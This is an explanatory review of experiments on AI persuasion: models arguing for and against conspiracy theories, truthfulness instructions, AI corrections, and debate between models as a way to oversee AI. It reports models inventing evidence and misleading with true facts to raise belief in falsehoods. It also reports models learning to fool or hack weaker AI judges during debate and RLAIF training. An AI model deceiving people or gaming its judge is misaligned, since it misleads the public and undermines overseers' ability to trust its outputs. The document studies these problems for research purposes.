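Study 4 repeated the comparison using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, all with their developers' default safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the models raised listeners' belief in the conspiracy theory when arguing for it and lowered it when arguing against it.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
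|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 16.1 | 25.3 |

The newer models moved belief further than GPT-4o did, and neither arguing for the conspiracy theory nor arguing against it was consistently more persuasive. The newer models also wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o. This fits the evidence that producing more text makes AI more persuasive, although the studies also recruited different people and differed in other ways.

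The same automated fact-check rated 40.7% of Claude's claims supporting the theories false, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's. Claude raised belief at least as much as the other two, so across these three models a higher share of false claims did not go with more persuasion.

When told to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%. Listeners in this group ended up 14.0 points less convinced of the theory than when they started. A developer can evidently make a capable model that resists this kind of request, but the other three models show that capability alone doesn't produce this resistance.

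Whether a model refuses to persuade also depends on the topic. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where Costello and colleagues asked it to. Its developer may consider conspiracy theories less dangerous than those topics.

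Study 4 did find a clear truth advantage in what people would share. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share each one. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and neither model's increase was statistically significant.

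People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since being wrong in public can damage their reputation. However, the researchers did not want to cause people to publish conspiracy theories, so the posts were imaginary and no real followers saw them.

### What a debunking conversation needs

The conversations in the 2024 experiments were long, polite and full of facts, with a source that seemed neutral, and any of these features could have changed people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The first experiment used a GPT-4 model.

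| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model used analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 11 September and the first responders. Participants' own explanations were consistent with this result. Those who became less convinced mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

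The other rows are weaker evidence than they look because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. Telling people about the AI's purpose might reduce the effect by a few points without the study detecting it. The instruction against evidence also removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations and logical argument, so "facts" here means all of them.

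The experiments with debaters left open whether an AI's long messages persuade because of their length or because of the claims in them. In the short version, the AI's replies had 52% fewer words but only 32% fewer claims, about 18 per conversation instead of 26, and belief fell at least as far as it did with the longer replies. This is modest evidence that the claims matter more than the length. It does not contradict the earlier finding that more claims go with more persuasion, because a cut from 26 to 18 is fairly small on a logarithmic scale and the experiment could easily have missed its effect.

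In the second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points. A single message answering the participant's own reasons for believing lowered it by 11.8 points, and an unrelated conversation lowered it by 1.4. After adjusting for starting belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message, without any back and forth, had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%.

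A list of facts that ignores a person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory lowers belief much less than an AI that argues with them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who suspected a conspiracy within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants talked with an AI that argued against their theory, some read a static list of what was known, and others had an unrelated conversation. The AI lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with the unrelated conversation, and by 5.6 and 6.5 compared with the list, so the list lowered belief by only about a point.

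The gap between the list and the single message suggests that relevance matters a great deal. This need not conflict with the finding that tailoring adds little to political persuasion, because tailoring a message to someone's age or party differs from answering the evidence they have just given.

When the first of these experiments began, almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories and more on urging caution. It also asked more questions, such as what evidence would support or challenge a participant's suspicions. This worked, though the effect was smaller than the 11 to 17 points in the experiments on established theories, where the model had decades of research to draw on.

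It is unclear whether such conversations make people more sceptical of the next theory. Two months after the first Trump experiment, the debunking group was less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a Michigan church, but it did find a small reduction in general conspiracy beliefs.

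All these experiments tested debunking, so they don't show that facts have to be real to persuade. If listeners can't tell invented facts from real ones, that would explain why GPT-4o did equally well on both sides. Jones and colleagues found that the truth advantage depends on the listener's confidence, and that it was significant for human persuaders but not for AI.

### Telling the model to be truthful

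If invented evidence helps make a false case persuasive, forbidding it should give the true side an advantage. In Study 3 of the two-sided experiments, the researchers removed standard GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Belief then rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for the theory, but still fell by 11.0 when it argued against it.

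The share of false claims in the conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% in Study 2 to 5.9% when GPT-4o was instructed not to make them. The model must therefore have been able to identify false claims fairly well.

Promotion became less effective in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often presented accurate information instead and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85.2%, it made a weaker case for the theory.

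A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose the compliant conversations had been as persuasive as the average one in Study 2, with a rise of 11.9 points. The overall average would then have been

0.852 × 11.9 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 8.0 points.

Disobedience alone would therefore have lowered the effect by 3.9 points, from 11.9 to about 8.0. The actual effect was 4.6, so weaker persuasion in the compliant conversations accounts for another 3.4 points. By this estimate, disobedience explains about half of the reduction, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to it.

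When the model did comply, its effect was about 64% as large as in Study 2, or between 7 and 8 points. A model that has mostly stopped lying can therefore still persuade people of something false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

A persuader could argue for the chemtrail theory, which holds that governments spray chemicals on the public from aircraft, using only true statements. The US Navy secretly released bacteria over San Francisco in 1950, aircraft release silver iodide to produce rain, and scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A listener who hears these facts together may well conclude that the trails behind airliners are suspicious if the persuader leaves out that they are ice crystals, formed from the water vapour in engine exhaust.

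The conversations with the most accurate claims support this explanation. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the most accurate quarter of each study's conversations promoting a theory, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. A few false claims may have contributed, since conversations under the truth instruction still contained slightly under one on average, but the persuasion did not depend on a large number of them.

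The size of the truth instruction's effect is less certain than the difference between the two sides within Study 3. The researchers randomly assigned people to a side within each study, but measuring the instruction's effect means comparing Studies 2 and 3, which recruited separately. Study 3's participants were about eleven years younger on average, and the researchers did not preregister it separately. The new prompt both removed permission to lie and demanded accuracy, so the results don't show which change mattered more. The study also didn't test the instruction against a determined propagandist, who would leave it out.

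### A second AI has the last word

Leaving participants with false beliefs would have been unethical, so in Studies 1 to 3, everyone whose AI had argued for a theory had a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the first one's false claims. Participants then rated the theory again. The correction therefore tested one AI's persuasion against another's on the same person.

One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the second conversation.

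The averages followed the same pattern as this extreme case. In Study 1 the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2 it lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below the start. GPT-4o also delivered the corrections in Study 4, where the first persuader was always a newer model. These corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for the theory.

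This is good evidence that people can recover from such a conversation if someone corrects it promptly. It does not show that truth beats falsehood when people hear both, because the first persuader had lost its credibility before the second conversation began. Participants had read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and they had to confirm that they understood this.

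The correcting AI had other advantages. It received the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to the first persuader, so it knew what to rebut. The first persuader could not reply to the correction, whereas it could in a debate where both sides face the same judge. The correction always came last, a few minutes after the original claims, and participants gave their final rating immediately afterwards. Outside an experiment, a correction may come weeks later or never reach the same person.

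These advantages seem to have mattered. In Study 1, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, while the AI that argued against theories from the start lowered it by only 12.1. The notice could account for the extra 7 points, but so could listeners' higher ratings at the start of the second conversation, which left more room for belief to fall. People may also have reasoned that a theory must be weak if an AI had to invent evidence for it, which would explain why they ended up believing it less than they had originally.

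In Study 4, people whose AI had argued against the theory also had a second conversation, and their belief stayed low afterwards. This does not separate the effect of truth from the effect of order, because the second AI's task was to correct false claims, not to argue for the theory.

A fairer test would vary the order and the warning independently. Some listeners would hear the false side first and others the true side first, and the researchers would warn only half of each group beforehand that the AI might lie in one of the conversations. They could measure belief in the conspiracy theory after the second conversation and correct the false claims only then, so nobody would leave misinformed. If belief ended up lower in both orders without a warning, that would be much better evidence that the true side is more persuasive.

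## Two copies of one model debating before a judge

Each side in a debate can answer the other, unlike in the corrections that followed the conspiracy conversations. If the debaters are copies of one model, neither is the better arguer overall, so a judge who picks the true answer more than half the time must either have already known something about the question or have found the true side easier to believe.

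*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two copies of a model as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so a debater gains as much from exposing its opponent's mistakes as from making a good case.

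The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a debater wins most often by being honest, so a model that practises against itself, as Go programs do, should learn to be honest.

### Why a lie should lose

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to decide how long a passport takes, without comparing every destination in the world.

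Debate can help a judge settle a claim that is too large to check directly. For example, there are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169, and the judge has time to check whether one number is prime, but not a thousand. Bob asks Alice how many primes lie below 500 and how many lie above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if Alice's two counts add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob points out a wrong count, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

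Irving and colleagues make this precise using complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. A judge limited to quick calculations can answer only fairly easy questions alone, but with two perfect debaters it can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which includes who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. They present this as an analogy, since no real model debates perfectly.

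"AI safety via debate" reported only one experiment, which was small and involved no language. Two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, and each tried to make the classifier choose the answer it was defending. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

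### What the argument needs

The argument needs several things to be true, and any of them can fail.

The judge has to get the last point right for the right reason. Suppose a judge decides 60% of debates on the arguments, getting 80% of those right, and the other 40% by picking whichever side wrote more. If both sides are equally likely to write more, the judge is right in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%, of debates. A bias that both sides can exploit equally makes the verdict noisier without favouring lies. But if the false side always writes more, accuracy falls to 48%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A liar could well exploit a bias more easily, because a liar can invent whatever suits the judge, while an honest debater has only the facts. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's bias.

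The evidence also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

The honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument. In the counting example, suppose Bob can tell that 169 is wrong but not which half contains the mistake. He would have to guess in each round, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. Once he picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend it honestly and win. An argument that contains an error neither side can locate is called an obfuscated argument. Such arguments are a serious problem for the original proposal because a debater's failure to refute an argument could count there as reliable proof of it, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

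The honest debater must also be able to do the computation its case requires. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme relied on an honest debater that could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, a number that roughly doubles each time the problem grows by one unit. They designed new rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side computes exponentially more. The same researchers later proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. These results concern idealised debaters and judges, so they don't measure how often a person is fooled.

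Finally, training has to reach the honest strategy and keep the model using it. A model could learn to be honest, get worse at countering lies because it no longer encounters any, and then start losing to them again.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

According to Michael and colleagues, OpenAI researchers ran debates between people in 2020, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. Several later tests used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long passages. The judge sees the question and the possible answers but not the passage, which the debaters have read and can quote. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates, in which judges could ask questions and make requests. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*,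 debate worked in this longer format when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got debate to work with language models, also with a hidden passage, and their human judges reached 88% accuracy.

Hiding the passage makes debate look better. A judge who hasn't read the story knows almost nothing about it, so any genuine quotation helps. A consultant picks quotations for only one side, and an opponent adds the ones the consultant left out. The judge may then do better mainly because two debaters have searched the text instead of one consultant. That is useful, but it's different from helping a judge see where an argument goes wrong.

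*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. If the advantage came from checking arguments, it should survive this change. The paper adds that *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic, where there is less information to hide from the judge. Carro and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, summarise the 2024 study as finding that debate without hidden information does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

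Hiding the passage from the judge is fairly realistic, since future AI systems will probably know things their supervisors don't. The judge's ability to trust the quotations is less realistic, because a question such as whether a research plan is sound rarely comes with a text in which software can look up the answer.

The comparison with consultancy can also overstate the benefit of debate. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to match a debate in which one side is always wrong. In ordinary use, however, a model mostly gives the answer it would choose itself. Elasky and colleagues therefore prefer to let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, which makes consultancy harder for debate to beat.

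### Judges who disagree about Covid

The closest test on a contested public question is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues. They recruited as judges 34 Americans with mainstream views on Covid and 34 sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges said whether a claim was true, spent three rounds with two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They could cite reliable sources and misinformation that the researchers had collected, and the consultants were told to put winning ahead of complete honesty.

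| Judges | Debate: right before → after | Consultancy: right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it among mainstream judges and, on average, raised it among sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a statistically significant difference. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, with a p-value of 0.2 reported in the study's text, so debate may have had no advantage over consultancy for them.

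Consultants were more persuasive when they were right. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, it changed the judge's mind in 74.7% of the 83 sessions where the consultant was right and 50.7% of the 140 where the judge was right. Some of this 24-point gap may come from the judges, because people who start with the right answer may have better reasons for it and be harder to move. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o moved people about equally far in both directions.

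Judges became more confident after consultancy whether or not they should have. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident a judge is and whether they are right, where lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges scored after consultancy.

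The overall advantage of debate rests on 448 sessions of each kind, but these are not fully independent because each judge did seven to nine of them. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice. The two groups started at nearly the same accuracy, but careful people may still benefit more from hearing two sides.

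The claims were also less divisive than the topic. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and another was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure. A sceptic has no particular reason to get those wrong, and the two groups started within a few points of each other. Asking the same people whether vaccines are safe would be a harder test of debate.

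For climate claims, the study used only AI judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Debate gave steadier results than consultancy, as it had with Covid. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on whether the correct debater spoke first.

### Ten topics that few people know

The most recent test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), used ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, exascale computing and 3D-printed organs. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair. They used reliable sources but did not have experts check the statements. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained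 an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of at most 100 words each. The two copies wrote at the same time, so neither had the advantage of replying last. The researchers also made a second version of every debate with the order swapped. The debaters used only what the model knew and had no secret text. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

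The study includes 507 human judgments, but its main result comes from 92 people. Before the debate, 38 of them (41.3%) were right, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) were. Nineteen had switched to the true statement and four had switched away from it. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this lopsided would happen about 3 times in 1,000. After correction for the many tests in the study, the p-value is 0.028.

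That is decent evidence that the judges improved, but guessing could explain some of the gain. They started below 50%, at 41%, because the false statements were deliberately plausible, and anyone who starts there and then guesses will drift up towards 50%. With 92 people, the final score of 57.6% has a margin of about 10 points either way, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it, and they improved less.

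| Group | People | Right before | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Across the groups, 58 people switched to the truth and 25 switched away from it. Carro and colleagues don't pool the groups, and the calculation is rough, but it suggests that debate raises accuracy by about 10 points instead of 16. Pooling also makes the result firmer, because people in the pooled data start near 50% and the final figure, with a margin of about 5 points, is above that.

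The comparison with consultancy is weaker. The 80 people who talked with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so consultancy showed no sign of helping. But with so few people, its true effect could be anything from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 12, so it is hard to say on these numbers alone that debate does better. Confidence changed more clearly, rising by 16 points after consultancy, from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100, and by about 10 points after debate.

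Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned about the topic or only about the claim being debated. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who judged the debated claim, but this was not significantly above chance. The researchers say the benefit appears to transfer, which is possible, but the data are also consistent with no transfer.

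### Three judges instead of one

If one judge is right 58% of the time, several judges should do better. The researchers sorted people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted, though its members never met. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence. If one judge picks the first statement with a confidence of 90 and two pick the second with 40 and 35, the first statement wins by 90 to 75, although a simple majority would choose the second.

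| How the group decides | Right before | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains have a corrected p-value of 0.028, the same as the main result. The weighted vote was the most accurate method the study tried with human judges, but it beat a simple majority by two groups out of 72, a lead far too small to matter.

Voting looks better than single judges partly for reasons of arithmetic. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

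p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.413 this is 37%, and for p = 0.576 it is 61%. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right, so an improvement that raises individual accuracy from below 50% to above it looks bigger after a vote. Voting doesn't make the debate more informative, but it is an easy way to get more accurate verdicts from it, as long as the judges are right more often than not.

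Discussing the debate did not make the group of 127 more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about 5 points.

### When the judge is also an AI

Human judges are slow and expensive, so any large-scale use of debate would need AI judges for most decisions. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the debates, and each model judged about 190 or more.

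| Judge | Right before | Right after the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant, and the rise only barely. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. These results are more mixed than the study's title implies.

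Most of these models probably knew the answers from training, so they had little to learn from a debate, which could still mislead them. Gemma, a very small model, ended up guessing. It may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both.

To give the AI judges something to learn, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% right to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, although it was the one that had benefited when given no belief. The researchers told each judge to stay in character but also to change its mind for a good enough reason. The models may differ mainly in how they resolve that conflict. If so, these results are weak evidence of how they would respond to a debate when their mistakes are their own.

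The study's most worrying finding is that AI judges on a panel change their answers more often when they are in the minority. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true belief and some with a false one, read a debate and then discussed it. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 53.8% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences.

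Minority judges who started with the true belief also gave up their belief more often than those who started with the false one (29.3% versus 21.1%), even though they had been slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise equal, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

That reading goes further than the evidence. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.22), and the researchers suggest that judges playing the mistaken role may just have stuck to it more firmly. The pattern also reversed in panels of different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, judges who were wrong and in the minority adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those who were right abandoned it 11.1% of the time, a statistically significant contrast with identical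 panels. The results suggest that copies of one model tend to follow the majority, whoever is right, and that a jury should probably not consist of copies. We can't conclude anything from this about people, whose discussions changed very little.

### Checking an answer in plain view

Elasky and colleagues ask when debate helps a weak AI judge if nothing is hidden from it. One copy of a model, the proposer, answers a question. Another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. Neither has to defend a position it would reject. A weaker model sees the question, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

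The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge that approves every answer therefore scores badly, even if most answers are right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
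|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The critic made a clear difference in three of the five pairings, and the gain there came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

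The successes differed from the failures in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if a critic says that a program breaks on a certain input, the judge can work through that input to check. In the two failures, the judges mostly noted the critic's disagreement as an opinion and did much less checking of their own than they had without a critic.

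This fits the 2018 theory quite well, since an objection only helps a judge who can settle it. It may also explain Gemma's collapse, although Elasky and colleagues did not test that model and warn that their diagnosis may not apply to debates with assigned sides. But there were only five pairings, and the most capable models were among the successes, so general ability might explain the pattern just as well.

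Rebuttals made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with the theory. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Debate works in the counting example because each exchange narrows the dispute. On these tasks, the critic found the error straight away or not at all, so there may have been little left to narrow.

### Training a model to debate

All of these experiments used models that were already trained and then instructed to debate. The original proposal was to train models by debate, which is a harder test because training reinforces whatever wins, including arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

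Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The ordinary method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), rewards the model for solutions the judge accepts. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic that attacks the solution. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, its writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

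Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, a typical case of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as before, and accuracy held up much longer.

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

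The peak gain of 2.1 points is small, although it closes 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers. Staying near the peak probably matters more, because people would want to use this method on questions with no answer key, where they can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop the training in time.

The judge was biased towards longer arguments, so in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless something restrains them. They also concede that a critic with 150 words sometimes cannot explain a subtle error properly. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solution's author reply to the critic made up for this,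 so rebuttals may be more useful in training than they were for Elasky and colleagues.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had worse results. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse over time. One difference they point to is that the problems in that study were easier, and the model could solve most of them before training. The two experiments disagree on whether debate reduces judge hacking, and both used mathematics problems and an AI judge, so it is too early to say which result is typical.

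No model in these studies was trained to win debates before human judges. Carro and colleagues' debaters only followed instructions and were limited to 100 words a turn, so people never judged a model that had been trained to exploit their weaknesses or could write without a length limit. AI's lead over champion debaters came from longer messages with more claims, so human judges could well be swayed by length too.

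## Whether the stronger model beats the weaker one

Debates between copies of one model can't show whether a stronger model beats a weaker one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is out of date.

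The models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, picked the winner. No people judged the debates and the questions had no correct answers, so the tournament measured only how well the models persuaded another AI.

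The strongest debater, o3, won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings using Khan and colleagues' formula. The ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They are centred on zero, so a negative rating only means that a model was below the average of these four.

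Only the gap between two ratings matters. Between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 it is 97.8 points, so o3's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−97.8 / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.57) ≈ 64%.

Each additional 100 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a model wins about 76% of the time with a 200-point lead and about 85% with a 300-point lead.

| Match-up | Rating gap | Win rate expected from the ratings | Actual win rate |
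|---|---|---|---|
| o3 v Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 64% | 61% |
| o3 v GPT-4o | 146 | 70% | 69% |
| o3 v Gemini 2.0 Flash | 199 | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 v GPT-4o | 48 | 57% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 v Gemini 2.0 Flash | 101 | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o v Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 58% | 56% |

Elo ratings rest on the assumption that a single number can describe each debater's skill. That assumption could easily have been wrong, for example if Gemini had been unusually good against o3 in particular, but the ratings match every result to within about four points.

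The stronger debater still didn't decide most outcomes. On a given question, the judge favoured the same answer in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever model defended it. The format also affected who won. When the debaters spoke in turn instead of writing at the same time, the second speaker won more often than chance in five of the six match-ups, and GPT-4o fell from third place to last, just behind Gemini.

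### Arguing for a position the model holds

Before the tournament, Carro and colleagues asked each model every question several times and in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which all four gave stable answers. They treated a model's stable answer as its belief. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their own answer than against it. In the debates where models spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as good as o3 when both defended their own answers. It finished well behind overall because it did much worse when it had to argue against its own answer.

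Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with the debaters. One of the questions was whether a judge should take a bribe, and Haiku probably answers it the same way the other models do. Each model argued both sides, so this agreement cancels out in the overall ratings, but not when the results are split by whether a model held the position it argued.

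GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which model had written them or what that model believed. It rated arguments against a model's own position clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence than arguments for it. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. But if the arguments for a model's own position were no better, they may have won because the judge agreed with that position.

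### Better instructions for the same model

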